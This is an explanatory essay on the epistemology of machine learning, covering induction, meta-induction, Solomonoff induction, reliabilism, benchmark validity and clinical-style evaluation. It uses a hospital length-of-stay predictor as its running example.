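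Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw on philosophers who reject a premise of Hume's argument, that all induction relies on one principle, the uniformity of nature. Elliott Sober points out that this premise does not follow from the fact that every inductive inference needs some assumption. Different inferences may need different assumptions, just as every patient has a birthday but they don't all share the same one. A forecast of hospital stays relies on particular facts about diseases and discharge practices, while a forecast of the tides relies on different ones.

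Samir Okasha denies that there are universal rules for turning data into beliefs, but he accepts Bayesian updating because its result also depends on the person's prior beliefs. John Norton goes further and rejects every formal scheme of induction, including the Bayesian one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald side with Okasha on this point, because they want to keep general algorithms and put the local assumptions into the class or model.

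Local assumptions are easier to examine than the uniformity of nature. For example, the hospital can ask its staff whether the discharge policy has changed. But as Sober himself emphasises, each local assumption still needs support, and that support will contain further assumptions, so an endless regress replaces Hume's circle. Okasha finds the regress less troubling than a single enormous assumption that nobody can test, though Sterkenburg and Grünwald do not think this settles the matter. Marc Lange disputes the local account of induction, citing historical episodes in which scientists made inductions with very little background theory.

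Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that a model-relative justification leaves both the class and the i.i.d. assumption unjustified. They add that justifying these requires further assumptions, which soon come from outside machine learning. For example, the hospital's choice of inputs may come from medical research, which rests on clinical observations not made by an algorithm. The hospital then faces the general problem of induction, which the no-free-lunch theorems have not made any worse.

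### Doing as well as any available method

Hans Reichenbach tried to answer Hume by arguing that, although we cannot show that induction will succeed, perhaps we can show that it succeeds if any method does. His version, which concerned the long-run frequencies of events, convinced few people. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has revived the strategy with the regret bounds from the previous section.

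Schurz's *meta-induction* predicts by combining the predictions of m other methods that the forecaster can observe. These may include statistical algorithms, doctors and even a self-declared clairvoyant. Spelda and Stritecky, in *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, describe it as a version of exponential weights that averages the methods' predictions instead of picking one method at random. Success in a round is a number between 0 and 1, and is higher for a smaller error. On every sequence of n outcomes, the success rate of meta-induction is below that of the best method by at most

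1.78 · √(ln m/n).

With 100 methods and 10,000 patients, this is 3.8 percentage points, and it tends to zero as n grows. The proof does not assume that the future resembles the past, so it avoids Hume's circle. Schurz then observes that methods which learn from experience have so far done better than clairvoyants, so a meta-inductivist now gives them most of the weight.

Spelda and Stritecky recommend this approach for predictors used in new places or against adversaries. The usual justification assumes that new cases are i.i.d. or exchangeable with the old ones, and any evidence for that assumption is itself inductive. They therefore propose to claim that the strategy for choosing a predictor is optimal given the present record of successes, rather than that the predictor will be reliable.

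Meta-induction also ties with every other method in Wolpert's average. But after 10,000 patients, no method on its list can beat it by more than 3.8 points, whereas it can beat a bad method by almost 100. This seems a good reason to use meta-induction, but, like any regret bound, the 3.8-point limit gives no reason to expect accurate predictions unless the list contains a good method. Someone has to choose that list, and it could omit any of infinitely many possible methods.

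### Past success cannot supply the first bias

Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the hospital cannot learn its bias entirely from earlier problems, because learning how to learn is another learning problem. There are 256 ways to assign a long or short stay to each of eight types of patient. Suppose the hospital has completely solved ten such problems, and a simple rule was correct in every one. All 256 assignments are still possible for the eleventh problem, and each occurs in equally many of the possible continuations. The hospital can expect another simple rule only if it already has a bias about sequences of problems.

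The same argument applies to evolution. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each of which gives a fixed answer from 0 to 18 to each of 19 questions. Every possible set of answers is equally common. Each day brings one question, and only the creatures with the right answer survive. After three days, all the survivors have answered three questions correctly, but only one in 19 of them will survive a new question on the fourth day, which is no better than chance. For selection to produce creatures that generalise, the initial population must already be biased. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that the chemistry of early life had such a bias, because functions that simple molecular machines can compute would have been more common.

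### Solomonoff induction from a vantage point

The first bias that Ebtekar and colleagues propose is towards short computer programs, an idea Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964. A universal computer is one that can run any program. If its program is made of random bits, M(x) is the probability that its output starts with the sequence x. A particular program of k bits turns up with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so sequences that short programs can produce get a higher probability. *Solomonoff induction* gives the next outcome a probability equal to M of the extended sequence divided by M of the sequence so far.

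Solomonoff induction is a Bayesian average over the predictions of all programs. On any sequence, its total log loss in bits exceeds that of any given program by at most about the program's length. However, which programs are short depends on the programming language.

Ebtekar and colleagues therefore give the computer access to q, which contains all the information the forecaster already has. For the hospital, this might include its archive, medical textbooks, software and every programming language it can use. They call this the *information vantage point*. A long program is then easily *accessible* if a short instruction can locate it in q. Write M^q for the resulting forecaster and L for total log loss. For every rival predictor with code p, and all data x,

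L(M^q, x) − L(p, x) ≤ I^q(p : x) + c.

The constant c depends only on the universal computer. The other term is

I^q(p : x) = log₂[M^(p,q)(x) / M^q(x)],

which is the number of bits that Solomonoff induction would itself save on the data x if it could also read the rival's code. Ebtekar and colleagues interpret it as the information about x in p that is not already available from q. The inequality holds because a universal forecaster that can read p can imitate it, and so do about as well. The rival's lead is therefore at most what M^q would gain by reading p.

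Suppose a rival takes 1,000 bits to specify from the hospital's vantage point. Ignoring constants, its total lead across 10,000 patients is at most 1,000 bits, or 0.1 bits per patient. By comparison, a forecast of 50 per cent incurs a loss of one bit per patient. A rival with next year's outcomes written into its code could lead by up to 10,000 bits, but nobody can write that program today.

A further theorem limits the chance of writing the rival's code by luck. If an r-bit program generates the code using random bits, the probability that the code has more than r + k bits of information about x is at most 2⁻ᵏ, again apart from a constant. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that, although M^q may predict badly, no realistic alternative will do substantially better.

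### What is left when a computer has to run it

M^q is not computable, and Ebtekar and colleagues present it as an ideal for unlimited computing power. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026), a chapter written before their paper, argues that such an ideal gives very little guidance to anyone who must use a real computer.

He starts from an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable forecaster, we can construct a sequence in which the forecaster gave each outcome a probability of at most 50 per cent. The forecaster then loses at least one bit per patient, or at least 10,000 bits over 10,000 patients. But a program that contains the forecaster's code and a few extra lines can compute the whole sequence and predict it perfectly. If that program takes 500 bits to specify from the hospital's vantage point, its lead of at least 10,000 bits far exceeds the limit of about 500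 that the theorem sets for M^q. So no computable forecaster can have the theorem's guarantee. Ebtekar and colleagues accept this conclusion.

A computer can approximate the ideal forecasts more and more closely, but there is no general way to determine how close it is at any stage. Sterkenburg points out that every such approximation loses the property that made the ideal attractive, its success on all computable sequences. The advice to approximate the ideal also excludes almost nothing, because any computable method counts as an approximation under some choice of universal computer and limit on computing time.

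The ideal itself also depends on the choice of computer. Any two universal computers give the same results up to a constant, but for a fixed archive that constant can be as large as we like. The vantage point partly answers this objection, because a hospital that prefers another programming language can include it in q. But the bias then comes from what q contains and how it is arranged. Ebtekar and colleagues make a similar point with Borges's Library of Babel, which contains every possible book. Unless its arrangement favours some books over others, the library is useless as a source of information, because directions to a book would be as complex as the book's text.

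Sterkenburg also doubts that the theory supports Occam's razor. Solomonoff induction succeeds on all computable sequences because it gives every computable hypothesis some weight, and other weightings that do the same would also succeed. Ebtekar and colleagues partly avoid this criticism by defending accessibility instead of simplicity.

Their theorem seems most valuable as an extension of Schurz's argument. It covers all programs instead of a finite list of methods, and allows a program to outperform the forecaster by more if it is harder to reach from what the forecaster already has. Like Schurz's bound, it doesn't guarantee that the best accessible predictor is any good, but unlike his, it can't be achieved by any algorithm. For a predictor that the hospital can run, it is more useful to follow Sterkenburg's advice and find out what its inductive bias is and which data that bias is appropriate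 for.

### Is the i.i.d. assumption circular?

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI*, object more strongly to statistical learning theory. They argue that a machine learns a true probability only if its estimates converge to that probability and it can derive this convergence from axioms, definitions and recorded data. A derivation that uses the i.i.d. assumption does not count, because the assumption does not follow from any finite record. They add that when the target is the true probability itself, such a derivation is circular, because the assumption presupposes what the machine is supposed to learn.

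The proof links three conditions in a loop. If the samples are i.i.d., the target is learnable in Valiant's sense, and if it is learnable, the machine can compute its own error. Being able to compute this error is equivalent to assuming that the samples are i.i.d.

Two of these steps appear to fail. Learnability requires the error to be small with high probability, but the machine need not be able to compute that error. Hoeffding's inequality, for example, bounds a risk that the hospital cannot compute. The last step treats identically distributed samples as if they all had to have the same true probability. In the earlier example, emergencies have an 80 per cent chance of a long stay and other patients 20 per cent, yet the records can still be i.i.d.

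Under the i.i.d. assumption, every patient has the same probability of a long stay, but that probability could be anything. If 4,000 of 10,000 patients stay long, the 95 per cent interval from Hoeffding's inequality runs from 38.6 to 41.4 per cent. If 6,000 do, it runs from 58.6 to 61.4 per cent. The assumption is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the data. Concluding that the probability is near 40 per cent therefore doesn't beg the question, because nobody assumed that it was.

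Kim and Kang are right that the i.i.d. assumption is unproved and that a single outcome does not reveal its probability, since a long stay is possible whether its probability was 30, 50 or 90 per cent. A hospital that defends the assumption by pointing to its past success is also reasoning in the circle Hume described. But that is a fault in the argument for the assumption, not in the derivation from it. Kim and Kang grant that the derivation is valid and that the theory is useful for calculating how many records a learner needs.

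Their own example of successful learning uses no such premise, and it does not handle new sentences. They define an "ideal corpus" that contains every sentence people have used up to some date, and take the probability of a sentence to be its frequency in that corpus. A machine with the whole corpus can find this probability by counting. A new sentence has a frequency of zero, which they agree cannot be its true probability, and they leave how to handle it as an open problem. The hospital can likewise count how many past patients stayed beyond a week without assuming anything about the future, but it wants to predict how long new patients will stay.

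A theorem can be useful even when its premise is unproved. Suppose two managers agree that the records are i.i.d. with a single probability of a long stay, but one expects it to be 20 per cent and the other 60. If 4,000 of the 10,000 patients stayed long, the theorem gives both a strong reason to revise their estimates to near 40 per cent. A third manager, who thinks the closure of the neighbouring emergency department has changed the mix of patients, can accept the theorem and still reject the forecast. The hospital needs evidence about the new patients to persuade her.

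## Can a record of past success replace a formal guarantee?

If the predictor has been right for 95 per cent of patients so far, the manager who doubts the forecast seems to have a reason to trust it, even without a formal guarantee. Several philosophers of machine learning defend this view with a theory of justification called *reliabilism*.

### Reliabilism about algorithms

Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979 that a belief is justified if the process that produced it has a high probability of producing true beliefs. Someone who reads the temperature from a good thermometer is justified in believing it, even without knowing why mercury expands. Vandenburgh (2023) explains in *Machine Learning and Knowledge* that the theory suits machine learning because a predictor's reliability is nearly the same as its accuracy. If a predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, someone who believes all its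 outputs will form true beliefs 90 per cent of the time.

Predictors are often less accurate in use than on test data, so users need a way to recognise reliable ones. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) proposes three types of *reliability indicator*. The first is technical performance, such as accuracy on validation data and the past success of the methods used. The second is the algorithm's connection with scientific knowledge, including whether experts helped to build it and whether its categories fit established theories. The third is social and includes debate, testing and replication by other researchers. Durán calls this theory *computational reliabilism*.

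One of Durán's examples is a neural network from 2016 that sorted about 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on the ranking measure used earlier for the lung-surgery predictor, where guessing gives 0.5. Durán still considers it unreliable, because no research on crime supports inferring criminality from a face. He contrasts it with BenevolentAI, a system that drew on established knowledge about genes, diseases and drugs to propose the arthritis drug baricitinib for Covid-19. Other researchers then debated the drug's dangers for patients with weak immune systems, and laboratory tests supported the proposal.

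In an earlier manuscript, *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, Durán defined reliability by how often an algorithm succeeds. He now defines it as a propensity to succeed over an appropriate range of cases, and adds that it is "not merely a matter of track record". A predictor that is wrong about 10 per cent of patients still has a 12 per cent chance of being right about all of its first 20. On the newer definition, a record is only evidence of reliability, and some assumption must link the two.

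Durán leaves open how to weigh the indicators when they conflict. Grote and colleagues raise a more serious problem, which is that expert judgement and a history of successful use are good indicators only where a field already has settled standards for using predictors, and the arrival of machine learning often unsettles them. Judges, for instance, disagree about how much weight to give algorithmic risk estimates. The indicators seem useful for finding faults, as with the photographs, but a hospital that has checked all of them still doesn't know whether its predictor will be wrong about 5 per cent of patients or 15 per cent.

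### Duede's objection

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that a record of success cannot justify reliance by itself. The record of deep learning as a whole is incomplete, because nobody knows how many attempts to train a network have failed. Even a complete record would be the wrong evidence, since other networks' successes and failures shouldn't count for or against a predictor that tests well.

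The test results of a single predictor are more relevant, but Duede finds them insufficient too. They carry over to new cases only if those cases come from the same distribution as the test data. Predictors with equal test scores can also behave differently in use, the underspecification problem described earlier. In many fields, extreme events are fairly common but so varied that a test sample misses most of them. And because nobody can read general rules from a network's weights, scientists cannot work out in advance where it will fail.

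Duede then asks whether we could trust neural networks for the same reasons we trust instruments or experts. A Geiger counter works because radiation physically causes a charge in its tube. A computer simulation applies equations and approximations that scientists can justify, and an expert can give reasons for a claim. None of these grounds for trust applies to a neural network. Duede still thinks scientists can be justified in relying on networks, but only by a new kind of justification, perhaps based on experiments that probe how a network behaves.

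The best answer to Duede comes from medicine. Doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that the drugs work. The philosopher Alex John London drew this parallel in 2019, and Ratti and Zuchowski (2026) develop it in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* Duede accepts that seventeenth-century astronomers could trust their telescopes without understanding the optics, because a stable physical process produced the image and careful tests could establish when the instrument worked. Instrument materials such as mercury and glass behave the same way everywhere, whereas a network's accuracy may not carry over to a new hospital. But a drug's effect also varies with a patient's age and other illnesses, and doctors still rely on trials. A model's opacity alone therefore doesn't make its record of success worthless.

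The mathematics supports this answer, because the bound for a held-out test requires i.i.d. records but no understanding of the predictor. The bound also limits the harm from rare cases. If one patient in 10,000 has an unusual condition, a test on 2,000 records has an 82 per cent chance of including no such patient, but these patients can add at most 0.01 percentage points to the error rate. Rare cases are a greater threat when a single error can be catastrophic, or when the loss has no upper limit.

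Duede is right that test results are not enough by themselves, because they also need the assumption that new cases resemble old ones. The same is true of drug trials. Opacity removes one way of checking that assumption. If staff can see that a rule depends on ward codes, they know it may fail when the codes change. With a neural network, they may discover that dependence only after the predictions have failed.

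### Which patients does the record describe?

Suppose one patient in ten is a transfer from another hospital. The predictor is right for 60 per cent of transfers and 98.9 per cent of other patients, which makes about 95 per cent overall. The next patient is a transfer. Both 95 and 60 per cent are correct figures for groups she belongs to, so how reliable is the forecast for her?

The figure for transfers seems more relevant because it uses more of what the hospital knows about her. But she is also under 40, and the predictor is right for 99 per cent of patients in that age group. A figure for transfers under 40 would use both facts, but there may be very few such patients in the records, and no past patient matches her in every respect. By Hoeffding's inequality, the margin of error at 95 per cent confidence is 3 percentage points for 2,000 test records, 10 points for the 200 transfers among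 them, and 43 points if only 10 of those are under 40.

Philosophers call this the *reference-class problem*. Alan Hájek argues that the choice of class can be made visible but not eliminated. On his website, the surgeon Rob Parisien applies this point to a program that detected fractures in X-ray images. Its apparent accuracy depended on cues such as the scanner and the priority doctors had given the image. Without those cues it scored 0.52, barely better than guessing. The original score applied to images from a particular scanner and hospital, requested with a particular priority, and nobody had realised that this was the reference class.

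Grote and colleagues describe Stefan Buijsman's proposal that a process needs to be reliable only over a range of similar cases wide enough that a correct output is not an accident. This explains why the 95 per cent figure is a poor guide for a transfer. However, someone must still decide which cases count as similar, which was the original problem. The hospital can at least choose some groups in advance, such as those whom errors would seriously harm or those likely to grow or shrink, and collect enough test records for each.

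### Could the prediction easily have been false?

Vandenburgh argues that even a reliable predictor may not deserve trust, because trust requires knowledge. Suppose a clock stopped at 8:14 and someone happens to look at it at 8:14. Reading clocks is a reliable way to tell the time, but this person's belief is true only by luck. A minute later, they would have formed the same belief and been wrong. Many philosophers therefore add a *safety condition*, which says that a person knows something only if their belief would be true in every similar situation in which they would hold it.

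Predictors that rely on accidental cues can violate this condition. In 2021, DeGrave and colleagues studied programs that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays. The images with and without the disease came from different collections, and the programs had partly learned to tell the collections apart, for instance by the space above the patient's shoulders. When the researchers combined healthy lungs with backgrounds from Covid patients, the programs did worse. If such a program correctly diagnoses Covid because of the background, the diagnosis is unsafe, since a healthy patient with the same background would have received it too. The program could still be accurate wherever the background and the disease usually occur together.

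Safety also depends on the surroundings. Vandenburgh imagines a program that mistakes SARS for Covid. If a hospital has 100 Covid patients and one SARS patient, and the program diagnoses them all with Covid, 99 per cent of the diagnoses are right. If the hospital has 100 of each, half are wrong. The correct diagnoses are then unsafe too, because each of those patients could easily have been someone with SARS.

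Using an irrelevant cue does not always make a prediction unsafe, so evidence that a predictor uses one is a warning but does not prove error. In an example adapted from Vandenburgh, a program gives 1 point for a high temperature and another 0.3 if the feverish patient is on ward E, and reports a fever when the total exceeds 0.5. An analysis of the program would show that it uses the ward, but the ward never changes its answer.

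Deciding which situations are similar is difficult. Comparing images pixel by pixel doesn't work, because moving a patient a few centimetres changes most of the pixels. Vandenburgh suggests counting a possible situation as similar if its probability exceeds some threshold. But the hospital then needs to know the distribution of its future patients, which the sampling assumption was supposed to supply.

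Some uses of a predictor also probably don't require knowledge. The hospital can plan its beds if it predicts roughly the right number of long stays, even if some predictions about individuals are lucky guesses. Requiring knowledge seems more reasonable when staff would send someone home based on one prediction. In both cases, it is useful to change the suspicious cues and repeat the predictions, because this shows which changes in the data would do harm.

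### What a benchmark score supports

Most public records of success in machine learning are scores on *benchmarks*, which are shared problems with a fixed dataset, a measure of success and a ranking of the entries. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, interpret these scores with ideas from psychological testing. They treat validity as a property of the conclusion that someone draws from a score, not of the test itself. A researcher should state the conclusion, list the conditions it needs, look for evidence for and against each one, and then narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. They discuss five kinds of inference:

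| Inference | Conclusion drawn from the score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The predictor will do as well on new cases from the same distribution | The test cases are independent of the predictor, i.i.d. and numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | It will do as well on other relevant benchmarks | Performance is stable across related problems and data, and the score is informative about other measures of success |
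| Conceptualisation | It will do as well at the general task | The problem captures the task, the data represent its categories, and the measure reflects success |
| Predictability | No predictor could do better | Researchers have tried sufficiently varied methods with enough data, and the data include the relevant inputs |
| Decision | People should act on the predictions in a certain way | The rule for acting serves its purpose, is fair to different groups and has no harmful wider effects |

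The conditions are sufficient but not always necessary. For example, a test can sometimes remain informative after repeated use, as the section on generalisation bounds explained.

Freiesleben and Zezulka apply the first three inferences to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Entrants in its annual contest could make five guesses for each photograph and were marked correct if one matched the label. The lowest error rate fell from 28.2 per cent in 2010 to 3.57 per cent in 2015. Does the 2015 figure mean that the best program would have an error rate of about 3.57 per cent on images in general?

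The test set had about 100 photographs per category, enough to measure generalisation with a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points. That margin is valid only if the programs are independent of the test set, and they were not, because researchers had used the same data for years. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. The accuracy of existing programs dropped by about 11 to 14 percentage points, but their ranking stayed the same. The drop was smaller for newer programs, which would not be expected if overuse of the old test set had caused it. The researchers instead attributed it to a change in the distribution, caused by subtle differences in how they had collected the new photographs.

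Results are similar for extrapolation to other datasets. A comparison of 16 networks found that their ranking on ImageNet was almost perfectly preserved on other image collections. Six learning methods that had brought gains on ImageNet brought similar gains on ImageNot, a dataset designed to be different. But error rates changed greatly between datasets, and small distortions of the photographs could cause sharp drops in accuracy. The ranking was also much the same under different measures of success, though the gaps between programs shrank when experts allowed several correct labels per photograph.

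ImageNet's conceptualisation is only partly justified. The categories are broad but uneven, with 90 added for breeds of dog. About 20 per cent of the photographs have more than one plausible label, but only one is counted as correct. Allowing five guesses was meant to compensate for this, but it also lets a program answer "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" for a picture of a miniature schnauzer and receive full marks.

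The remaining two inferences would need other evidence. A score of 3.57 per cent does not rule out a better program, and whether someone should act on the program's answers depends on how serious its mistakes would be. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which programs are better at classifying images, but not claims about how often they will make mistakes. Such a ranking would help the hospital choose a predictor, but not decide how many spare beds to keep.

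### When low scores and tied scores mislead

Poor results need the same care. In the 2017 Fragile Families Challenge, researchers used survey data from more than 4,200 American families and submitted 160 predictors of six outcomes for 15-year-olds, such as school grades and hardship at home. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average, the best scores were 0.19 for grades and 0.23 for hardship. Some researchers wondered whether life outcomes are simply unpredictable.

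Freiesleben and Zezulka find that this conclusion goes too far. The data contained nearly 13,000 variables, about three for every family, which makes learning difficult. The data also lacked relevant information. Later interviews with 40 of the children and their families revealed, for example, that one girl got better grades than predicted because she had strong support outside her immediate family, which the survey had not recorded. In another study, predictions of the hourly wages of people in their forties scored 0.53. The low scores still suggest that predictions from the data usually available will be poor, especially for young and disadvantaged people.

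The challenge also shows that rankings can be unstable. When researchers resampled the test data, the top entry for predicting school grades changed more than half the time, because the best entries had such similar scores.

Models with the same overall score can also differ greatly on a particular task. Some recent benchmarks for language models combine several problems, and Freiesleben and Zezulka note that this raises further questions about how to aggregate the scores. Suppose an index averages a writing test and an arithmetic test. A language model that scores 90 on writing and 60 on arithmetic gets 75, and so does one that scores 60 on writing and 90 on arithmetic. But a hospital that wants help calculating bed numbers needs arithmetic, where the two models are 30 points apart.

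ImageNet rankings carried over to other benchmarks because those benchmarks also involved classifying images. An index that covers many abilities is less similar to any particular job, so its ranking is weaker evidence about which system will do that job better.

### Do all estimates of reliability need assumptions?

Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, argues that every estimate of error depends on assumptions that data cannot fully justify. He starts from *underdetermination*, the philosophical term for the fact that infinitely many theories fit any finite set of data, and that for any prediction, some theory fits all the past data and also implies that prediction. For example, someone who wants a neural network to predict a 40-day stay for the next patient can add that stay to the training data, and a large enough network can fit it along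 with everything else.

Testing the assumptions helps but does not remove the problem. Physicists tested Newton's laws for more than two centuries before discovering that the laws do not always hold. Scorzato distinguishes *statistical* errors, which have a known distribution, from *systematic* ones, such as a faulty measuring device or an unrepresentative sample. Researchers can estimate systematic errors only by making further assumptions, for instance about how the device goes wrong.

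Every guarantee about future cases in the earlier sections depends on assumptions. The worst-case theorems for arbitrary sequences are not exceptions, since they bound regret or average coverage over time and don't give an error rate for the next patient. But some assumptions are weaker than others, and some are easier to check. A held-out test assumes that the test patients represent future ones. A Bayesian interval from a linear formula with normal noise assumes that too, and also that the formula and the shape of the noise are right. The hospital therefore has good reason to prefer the held-out test when it only wants to know an error rate.

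Scorzato also holds that people must be able to interpret a predictor before they can assess its reliability. This does not follow from the need for assumptions alone, because a held-out test requires no assumptions about how the predictor works. Interpretation becomes more valuable when the hospital expects its patient population to change and has no test records from the new population.

### Standards from clinical testing

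Ratti and Zuchowski propose that developers of predictors borrow from how medicine tests treatments. They build on work by London and Jonathan Kimmelman, who argue that drug testing produces both a drug and information about the dose, the timing, the patients who benefit and the outcomes to expect. Without this information, the drug is not a useful treatment. Doctors use this information to judge whether a new patient is similar enough to those in the trials.

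The counterpart for a predictor is a *learning ensemble*, a body of information in three parts. The first describes the conditions in which the predictor should work, including the source and quality of its data, the equipment and the intended users. The second describes its performance, with results for important subgroups and reasons for the chosen measures. The third explains what the predictor is for and why its outputs serve that purpose. Together, the three parts should give reasons to trust the predictor where it was developed and help others judge whether it will work elsewhere. Reporting guidelines for medical AI already include much of this.

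A predictor can appear accurate on past data and still be unsafe to rely on, as two examples show. In 2020, researchers reported that a predictor could detect cancer from microbial DNA with an accuracy of 95 to 100 per cent. Scientists who re-examined the data in 2023 found that many of the supposedly microbial sequences were probably human, since databases of microbes contain mislabelled human DNA. Some of the microbes that the predictor relied on had never been found in people, which should have been a warning. Another predictor rated pneumonia patients with asthma as having a low risk of death. Their risk was low in the data because hospitals treated them intensively, so it would be dangerous to use the predictor to decide who needs treatment.

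A learning ensemble provides reasons for trust but no probability of error, and Ratti and Zuchowski do not say how much evidence is enough. The analogy with drugs is imperfect because a drug's molecules are the same in every hospital, whereas a predictor's inputs depend on how each hospital orders tests and records diagnoses. Developers may also retrain the predictor after its approval.

The hospital could also run a randomised trial, showing the forecasts to a random selection of wards and comparing how well wards with and without them manage their beds. This would measure the effect of using the predictor, including any changes in how staff treat patients because of a forecast. Grote and colleagues favour such trials for predictors that support clinical decisions, but warn that the trials raise methodological problems that drug trials do not.

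Even without a trial, better records would have helped the hospital when the neighbouring emergency department closed. If the developers had reported separate error rates for planned admissions and emergencies, the hospital could have calculated the new overall rate before the extra patients arrived. The calculation assumes the rate within each group stays the same, which the hospital can check as those patients go home.
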